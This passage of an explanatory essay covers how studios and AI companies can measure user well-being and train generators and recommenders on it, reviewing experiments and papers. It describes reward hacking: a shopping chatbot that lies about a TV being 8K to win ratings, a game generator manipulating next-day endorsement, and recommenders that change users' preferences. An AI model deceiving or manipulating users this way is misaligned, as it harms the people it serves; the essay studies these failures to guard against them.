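A studio can test whether a game changes players' well-being with a randomized pause. It recruits volunteers, pays a randomly chosen group of them to stop playing for a few weeks, and compares that group with the rest. A panel cannot easily show causation, because people may play more when they are already unhappy. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of experiment with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. People who deactivated their accounts for four weeks reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations,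 and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

Effects this small require large experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.09 SD, that is about 1,940 people per group, although surveying them beforehand can reduce the number. If a change to a game raises enjoyment by 0.3 SD, 175 people per group are enough to detect it. Most studios can therefore test individual features against enjoyment, but only a large one could test its whole game against well-being.

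Pausing a game also measures its effect only relative to whatever people do instead. Players commonly play many games on several platforms, as Ballou and colleagues point out in describing the Open Play data. If people who give up one puzzle game switch to another, the experiment may find no effect even though both games are harmful or both are good.

### Choices made in advance

People can also reveal what they want by making choices before they are tempted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this in *Digital Addiction* with about 2,000 American smartphone users. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for their apps. The limits were optional, but access to them reduced use of six apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, by about 16%. People with no self-control problems would have had little reason to restrict themselves.

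The researchers also paid some participants to cut their use for about three weeks. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of it had been habit. Using an economic model fitted to these results, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure is a share of the time people spend on these apps, not the share of users who are addicted, and the time may still be enjoyable.

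The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions and applies to social media, not games. It is higher than the 16% reduction partly because limits do not fully make up for people's lack of self-control. The study found that people are partly unaware of this lack, so some will set looser limits than they need.

A game could collect similar evidence by asking "How many levels do you want to play tonight?" and recording how far players go over. Players may go over because the levels were better than expected or because their self-control failed. Asking them the next day whether they are glad they continued would help distinguish the two. The first question may also change players' behaviour, because it suggests that they need a limit.

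Offering players money to skip a session can show how much they value playing. A player who turns down $5 to skip tonight's session presumably expects it to be worth more than $5, at least if they decide that morning. If they decide in the middle of a streak, their answer may only show how much they want to avoid losing the streak.

Time limits and payments measure how much people want to play. To find out what they want more of, a studio can ask them to divide a budget among different kinds of content. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* did this with posts from news sources of varying quality. Young adults first spent a minute scrolling through eight posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave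 more coins to high-quality sources, but did not react to those sources more often.

Asking players to divide ten coins among a game's features records how strongly they want each one, which a single click does not. A player might give six coins to new puzzles, three to the story and one to daily challenges. If daily challenges take up half of that player's time, the studio has a reason to investigate. But because players must spend all ten coins, a game with eight dull features would receive as many as a game with eight good ones, so it would help to let players keep coins they don't want to spend.

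This experiment cannot show how common such conflicts are. Its final sample had 20 people, and the researchers had excluded those who showed no gap between their coins and their reactions. They also defined a gap loosely, counting anyone who reacted to low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none. Ten coins across eight posts average 1.25 each, so a person with no strong preferences could qualify.

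### Can people's answers be trusted?

A studio needs to ask players about what its logs don't contain, such as whether a session was fun. A common objection to all these questions is that people misremember, and in the diary study the correlation between how much people said they had played and how much they really had was only 0.28. But the studio can get playing time from its logs, and for other questions it can help players remember by asking soon after a session or showing them a record of what they did.

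People may also give the answers they think others approve of. Some will exaggerate their regret because they feel that adults should not play games all evening, and others will praise a game to please its developer. If this shifts ratings of two versions by the same amount, it cancels out when a studio compares them:

$$(\text{true}_A + \text{bias}) - (\text{true}_B + \text{bias}) = \text{true}_A - \text{true}_B$$

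The subtraction fails if the bias differs between versions. Players may give higher ratings when a lovable character asks for them than when they rate from a plain menu, so the studio should ask for ratings the same way in every version.

A harder problem is that people adapt to what they get. Someone who has only played games with daily streaks may think the pressure is normal and report no frustration. Preferences can shift with exposure, as they did in the month-long chatbot trial, where people came to like the colder versions more. One remedy is to let people experience an alternative before asking what they prefer. In the Facebook experiment, people valued the service less after four weeks without it. Their new valuation may not be the right one, but they made it after experiencing life both with and without Facebook.

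Finally, people may undervalue idle fun when they stop to reflect. In the news study, the researchers asked participants to design an ideal feed for a fictional person, partly to reduce their need to present themselves well. Only five of the 20 participants mentioned entertainment as a value, the fewest for any of the six values with fully reported counts, while 11 mentioned trustworthiness. News may be a special case, but a similar exercise for games could favour worthy strategy games over silly ones.

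Studios can reduce this bias by asking about realistic alternatives. In the diary study, gaming most often replaced other digital media, so studios could ask whether an evening of PowerWash Simulator was better than scrolling through videos. Comparing the evening with learning Spanish is less fair and will probably make the player feel guilty. The PowerWash results also give some support to idle play, since mood rose most in the sessions that players began in low spirits.

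### Should the reflective self have the last word?

If a player enjoys an evening of play and regrets it later, the studio has to decide which judgement counts. The case for the later judgement is that it can take account of things the player ignored at the time, such as an exam or an argument with a partner. It is also closer to how people run their lives, since they make plans, set alarms and ask friends to stop them doing things they would otherwise do.

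Someone who wakes up tired is a biased judge of the night before, because the pleasure is over and only the tiredness remains. The fun they had at the time was just as real as their complaint the next morning. Someone who sets a limit in advance does not yet know how good the evening will be.

The choice can change which design looks better. In the model that compares feeds to potato chips, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the impulsive self's enjoyment no value. Utility was 4.75 at the starting point and 1 with the more moreish content. Suppose that each item viewed after the reflective self wants to leave still gives *m* units of pleasure. There are 0.25 such items at the starting point and 4 with the moreish content, so the utilities become

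$$4.75 + 0.25m \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 4m$$

These are equal when *m* is 1, which is also the value of the time each item takes up. The moreish content is still worse if the extra items are less enjoyable than that, but better if they are more enjoyable, in which case the reflective self is wrong to object. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much people enjoy the extra time and what they would otherwise have done with it, both of which a studio can measure.

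Some of the disagreement between players' reports during a session and their later judgements is about values, which measurement cannot settle. A reasonable approach is to use them for different questions. The reports are the best evidence of which levels are fun. The later judgements are better evidence of how long players should play and what it should cost them, particularly if players give the same answers when asked again and reminded of how much they enjoyed themselves. Where players still disagree with one another, the studio can let each of them decide.

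### Which failure each measure detects

| Measure | Failure it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment question during play | People keep playing through parts they find dull | Later regret |
| PXI | Unclear goals, awkward controls or unsuitable difficulty spoil a session | Pressure to come back |
| Need-frustration questions | Players feel forced, incapable or excluded | Enjoyable sessions that last too long |
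| Endorsement on reflection | People enjoy a session but wish they had stopped sooner | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Well-being panel | Players' lives get worse as they play more | Whether the game is the cause |
| Randomized pause | The game crowds out something better | Small effects, or harm to a few people |
| Self-imposed limit | People play more than they planned | Players who do not foresee the problem |
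| Temporary payment to play less | Habit keeps use high, so it stays lower after the payment ends | Whether people enjoyed the play they gave up |
| Coin allocation | The game gives players too much of what they want least | Whether any of the options are good |

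## How can benefit be built into training?

If a studio asks players the next day whether they are glad they played, only a few percent will answer. A level generator makes thousands of levels a day and needs a score for each one. The studio can train a reward model on the answers it has and use it to predict those scores. But logs of what every player did can easily outweigh so few answers in the training data, and the generator may learn to exploit the reward model's predictions.

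### One answer in ten thousand views

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, trains its ranking partly on a questionnaire. Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. To avoid annoying people, Kuaishou asks on about 0.5% of views, and under 2% of those questions get a response. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, but a million records of how long people watched. The answers would hardly affect a single model trained on both.

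Kuaishou's solution is to give the answers their own small part of the model. The main part turns the details of a viewer and a video, *x*, into a list of numbers by multiplying them by a large matrix *W*. An add-on called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) multiplies the same details by two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model adds the results:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Training on users' viewing behaviour can adjust *W* but not the add-on. The questionnaire answers train both the add-on and a separate network that learns to score satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. The add-on is small enough to learn from little data. If *W* had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million adjustable numbers, while an add-on eight columns wide would contain 16,000.

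The feed itself still uses the main ranking, so Kuaishou needs a way to pass on what the questionnaire network has learned. It does this with a preference loss, a penalty computed on pairs of videos where the answers favour one over the other. Let *m* be the gap between the main ranking's scores for the two videos, measured in logarithms, and *q* the same gap in the questionnaire network. The penalty is

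$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-0.1\,(m - q)}\right)$$

It grows as *m* falls further below *q*, which trains the main ranking to separate the two videos at least as clearly as the questionnaire network does.

Kuaishou tested the method for seven days on 5.1% of its traffic, in two parts of the service:

| Change compared with the existing ranking | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
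| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

People were slightly more satisfied and also watched more. This is good news for a company worried that surveys will reduce engagement, but it doesn't show how the method would treat a video that people watch for longer but like less. A week is also too short to tell whether people will tire of a feed. Because the question appears while the video is playing, it measures something close to fun, not whether people are later glad they watched.

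When Li and colleagues increased the weight of the questionnaire-based preference loss, the ranking at first got better at predicting questionnaire answers and then got worse. They attribute the decline to a heavy weight weakening what the model learns from behaviour. Viewing behaviour evidently contains a lot of information about satisfaction, and a hundred answers per million views cannot replace it.

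### A survey chosen because it predicts retention

Meta tried a different question in *Retentive Relevance*, where Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, including some about videos that people had skipped.

Some kinds of people answer surveys more often than others, so the researchers gave extra weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. Suppose a game has 1,000 keen players, of whom 4% answer, and 1,000 occasional players, of whom 1% answer. If 90% of the keen respondents and 50% of the occasional ones are satisfied, the raw average is 82%. Counting each occasional player's answer four times gives 70%, which is right for the two groups together. The correction works only for differences that the company can observe. It would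 not account for players who don't answer because they resent the game, if their records look like everyone else's.

A model using each person's past behaviour predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would come back the next day. Adding their answer about a single video raised the accuracy to 83%, but adding their answer to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%.

Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video, and used the prediction, *p*, to adjust the ranking:

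- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the video moves down, and the penalty grows as *p* falls.
- If *p* is in between, nothing changes.

In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, barely more than the margin of error. Complaints changed more, with reports of bad content falling by 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%.

That drop in complaints is a real gain. Another is that the survey links the intention to return to one video, whereas an actual return visit could be due to any of the hundred videos someone saw the day before, or to none of them. The survey helped most for people with little history on the platform, who have the least data in the logs.

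A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention discards opinions that don't track retention. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time comes close to measuring benefit. That question failed the test because it didn't improve forecasts of return visits, as one would expect if it captures something missing from the logs. Similarly, a player with a 200-day streak who finds a game a chore could truthfully answer "very likely" when asked about coming back tomorrow. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern short-term return and do not establish longer-term value to users.

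### Inferring value from return visits

A company could also skip the survey and look more closely at when people return. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on the potato-chip model, in which an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a session. They assume that a session can bring someone back for either self's reasons, but that the impulsive pull fades faster. The rate at which a person opens the app is

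$$\lambda = \mu + \sum_{\text{past visits}} \left( a_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 s} + a_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 s} \right)$$

Here *μ* is the person's ordinary rate of visiting and *s* is the time since each past visit. A session triggers *a*₁ extra visits through impulse and *a*₂ through value, and these effects fade at rates *β*₁ and *β*₂. In most of the paper's experiments, *β*₁ is 4 and *β*₂ is 1. If time is in days, 2% of the extra visits from impulse are still to come after one day (*e*⁻⁴), compared with 37% of those from value (*e*⁻¹).

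Moreish puzzles would bring a player back several times the same evening, while good ones would bring them back over the following days. A program can estimate both effects for each type of content by comparing what people saw with when they returned. It can then recommend whatever has the largest *a*₂, the longer-term effect. The calculation does not use session length.

The researchers proved that the two effects can be separated if they fade at different speeds, then tested the method on simulated users. The method recovered the true values and recommended the most valuable items. A system that combined both effects, as engagement does, provided only about half as much value when the effects conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them.

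The method relies heavily on the assumption that only value has lasting effects. That assumption fails for compulsion, where something other than value keeps bringing a person back, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. The method might correctly treat near misses as a brief pull. But a daily streak can bring someone back every day for months, so the method would count it as value, and a generator trained on *a*₂ would learn to build streaks.

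It also needs a lot of data. One experiment used about a million visits from a single simulated user. A player who opened a game three times a day would take more than 900 years to make that many visits, so a studio would have to pool data from players with similar tastes. Even then the signal might be weak, because in the diary study of regular players, a more satisfying session hardly changed the chance of playing the next day.

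### Asking after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses ratings that users give too early. In its example, a customer using a shopping chatbot wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the shop has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves mildly disappointed. If it claims that one of them is 8K, the customer buys it and rates the chatbot highly, because they have not yet switched the television on.

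The researchers trained chatbots on both kinds of rating. A second language model played the customer, who chatted, decided what to buy and rated the service. In ordinary training, the customer gave the rating straight after the conversation. In the new method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer first found out whether the product met the requirement. The researchers also calculated the customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would have a utility of 0.8.

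With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the trained chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
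| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer either chatbot.

Hindsight works here because the chatbot's words cannot change the outcome the customer sees. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong. A simulator might get details about televisions wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

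Games are harder because whether a television is 8K is a fact, while a simulation of how a player will feel tomorrow morning is only another AI judge's guess. But unlike a shop, a studio can wait a day and ask the player. The delay matters less than it seems, because a reward model trained on last month's next-day answers can score a new level immediately.

### Three designs for a puzzle game

The choice of training signal can determine which game gets made. Suppose a generator has produced three designs for a studio's puzzle game. Design A has varied levels and a natural place to stop. Design B has similar levels but adds streaks and near misses. Design C is a short daily puzzle. The studio records how long people play, asks them to rate each session out of 10 when it ends, and asks the next day whether they are glad they spent the time.

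| Design | Minutes per session | Instant rating | Glad the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 7.5 | 80% |
| B | 45 | 7.8 | 45% |
| C | 10 | 6.0 | 70% |

Rewarding a generator for minutes spent or instant ratings would favor B, while rewarding it for next-day endorsement would favor A.

Collecting endorsements is practical when the differences are this large. About 26 answers per design would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between A and B. Detecting the smaller gap between A and C would take about 290 answers per design, which means asking nearly 10,000 players about each design if 3% respond.

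A studio that wants people to play a lot and be glad of it could combine the measures, but the winner depends on whether the score subtracts the minutes people regret. Multiplying minutes by endorsement gives "endorsed minutes" of 16 for A, 20.25 for B and 7 for C, so B wins again because its sessions are long enough to make up for the regret. If the studio subtracts the regretted minutes, assuming that sessions are equally long whether or not people regret them, A wins with 16 − 4 = 12, while B scores 20.25 − 24.75 = −4.5 and C scores 7 − 3 = 4.

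Adding the measures together is also risky. If the reward is the endorsement percentage plus *w* points for each minute, B beats A whenever

$$45 + 45w > 80 + 20w$$

which is true for any *w* above 1.4. Nobody knows the right value of *w*, and a commercial team has reasons to raise it.

### Limiting the optimization

Capping the minutes that count toward the reward reduces the harm from that mistake. If minutes stop counting after the twentieth, A and B get the same reward for time, and no value of *w* can make B score higher. Training still rewards the generator for making a two-minute game longer, but not for stretching a 20-minute session to 45. Meta's fixed boost is similar, since a video with a predicted score of 0.95 gains no more than one with 0.77. The studio has to choose the cap, and a limit that suits a puzzle game would be far too low for a long strategy game.

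Early stopping limits how far training goes. As with the chatbots whose true quality rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, a generator may improve for a while before it starts exploiting errors. To find the turning point, a studio can pause training at intervals, release some of the new levels to a small group of players, and compare their answers with the predictions. Again with invented figures:

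| Training steps | Predicted endorsement | Players' actual endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 78% | 77% |
| 200 | 85% | 80% |
| 300 | 91% | 74% |

The studio should go back to the version from step 200. It should also ask a new group of players to rate that version, because its winning score is probably partly due to luck. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes a remedy called experiment splitting, in which a company uses one part of the data to pick the winner and the other to measure how well it does.

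Fresh answers to the same question can show that a reward model predicts the answers badly, but not that the question itself is flawed. To detect a flawed question, the studio needs a held-out measure, which is a different kind of evidence that it never uses for training. For example, it could keep a random group of players on the old version of the game for a year or more and compare how they are doing with players on the new version. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms never run one for longer than three months. Long tests are also harder for small companies, which have fewer users to spare.

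### How a generator could game endorsement

Suppose the studio now trains on next-day endorsement alone and gives the generator control of the whole game, including the screen players see the next morning. The generator produces Design D, which keeps the streaks and near misses from Design B but opens each day with a cheerful character. The character thanks the player, shows a chart of "brain power gained" and then asks whether they are glad they played, and most people say yes.

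The studio has also been asking a random sample of players, before they start, when they would like to stop. It has never used these answers in training. The figures are invented:

| Design | Glad the next day | Played over ten minutes past their own limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% |
| B | 45% | 58% |
| D | 86% | 58% |

D has the highest endorsement of any design so far. Its new morning screen has changed people's answers, but the last column shows that they still overrun their limits as often as they did with B. Overrunning doesn't prove harm, but if D were really better than A, it would be odd for so many more people to overrun their own limits. The studio could settle this by emailing the endorsement question, without the chart, to a random half of D's players.

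That particular trick is easy to prevent if the studio keeps the question, its timing and everything shown just before it out of the generator's control. Others are harder to block:

| How endorsement could rise | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Sessions become so short and bland that nobody regrets them | Enjoyment ratings during play |
| Unhappy players leave, so only contented ones answer | A survey of people who have stopped playing |
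| Players learn to expect less from their evenings | Their judgement after a few weeks without the game |

Each of these measures stays useful only while the generator cannot learn from it. A studio that checks self-set limits and discards every version that fails is also optimizing for that check, though more slowly. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. OpenAI reportedly did this kind of selection when it used return visits to help choose a version of GPT-4o. A studio can reduce the problem by limiting the number of versions it tests and keeping one measure for a final check.

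### Changing what players want

The last row of that table points to a problem that better survey design cannot remove. A system can raise its score by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a simple case. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one anyway, he hates it, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer. From then on he values each one at 100. Showing him nothing of the kind scores 0. Over *H* recommendations, converting Bob earns

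$$-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)$$

This is positive whenever there are more than two recommendations. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him and record him as satisfied.

Asking Bob afterwards makes the problem worse, because the converted Bob approves of everything, including the recommendation he hated when it arrived. The system is therefore rewarded for converting him from the first step. Carroll and colleagues associate this objective with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, and warn that it doesn't account for whether the system influenced the person judging. Next-day endorsement resembles this objective because it also lets the later self judge the earlier one.

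They compared eight objectives and found a flaw in every one. Six of them apply to a game as follows:

| Judge the game by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What the player wants at each moment | It pays to create wants that are easy to satisfy |
| What the player wants at the end | The player's earlier objections count for nothing |
| What the player wanted at the start | The game keeps serving a taste the player has outgrown |
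| The next moment only | Clickbait still pays |
| What the player would have wanted without the game | The game gets no credit for developing a better taste |
| Every version of the player, allowing only what all of them prefer to no game | There may be nothing left to allow |

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan to change somebody slowly, but it will use clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Looking further ahead lets it learn that clickbait backfires, but also gives it time to make up any reward it loses while changing people. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a changed person would yield more reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them.

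Some influence on what players want is welcome. A good puzzle game may teach people to enjoy problems they would once have found tedious, and most of them would thank the designer. A formula cannot always distinguish an acquired taste like this from a manufactured craving, because the mathematics can be identical. But a studio can detect that players' wants are shifting by comparing them with those of a random group who are not playing. It can then describe the change to people who have not yet started and ask whether they would want it to happen to them. If they would dislike becoming the kind of player who endorses Design D, the endorsement deserves less weight.

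### What AI companies say they train for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), published a few months after the GPT-4o episode, rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company said it cared more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced break reminders for long sessions, but it still counts return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Judging success by whether people did what they came for suits someone checking a lab result better than someone spending an evening in a role-play, who may have come only for company.

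OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a section called "No other objectives" commits the company to optimizing responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Training for longer sessions would still be consistent with this commitment if OpenAI judged the extra time to be good for people, which is hard to measure. The Spec is also partly a target. OpenAI says the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

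Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution, which it says directly shapes how Claude behaves. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models.

Outsiders can test some of this. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to audit 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main analysis used each company's models as judges, to see whether they follow the company's rules even by their own assessment. OpenAI has also released its own test suite for the Model Spec. Tests like these could show whether a chatbot flatters people or tries to keep them talking after they say goodbye.

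Testing a chatbot on short prompts cannot show what the company rewarded in training. If one company trained on users' endorsement and another on return visits, their chatbots could answer 2,360 short prompts almost identically and differ only over weeks of use. Outside researchers can look for those differences by randomly assigning volunteers to different chatbots for a month, as one trial did with warm and cold versions. To check a company's promise not to optimize for time on site, an auditor would need access to its internal training records and A/B tests, including the reward's formula, the weight on each signal and the results that decided which version to release.
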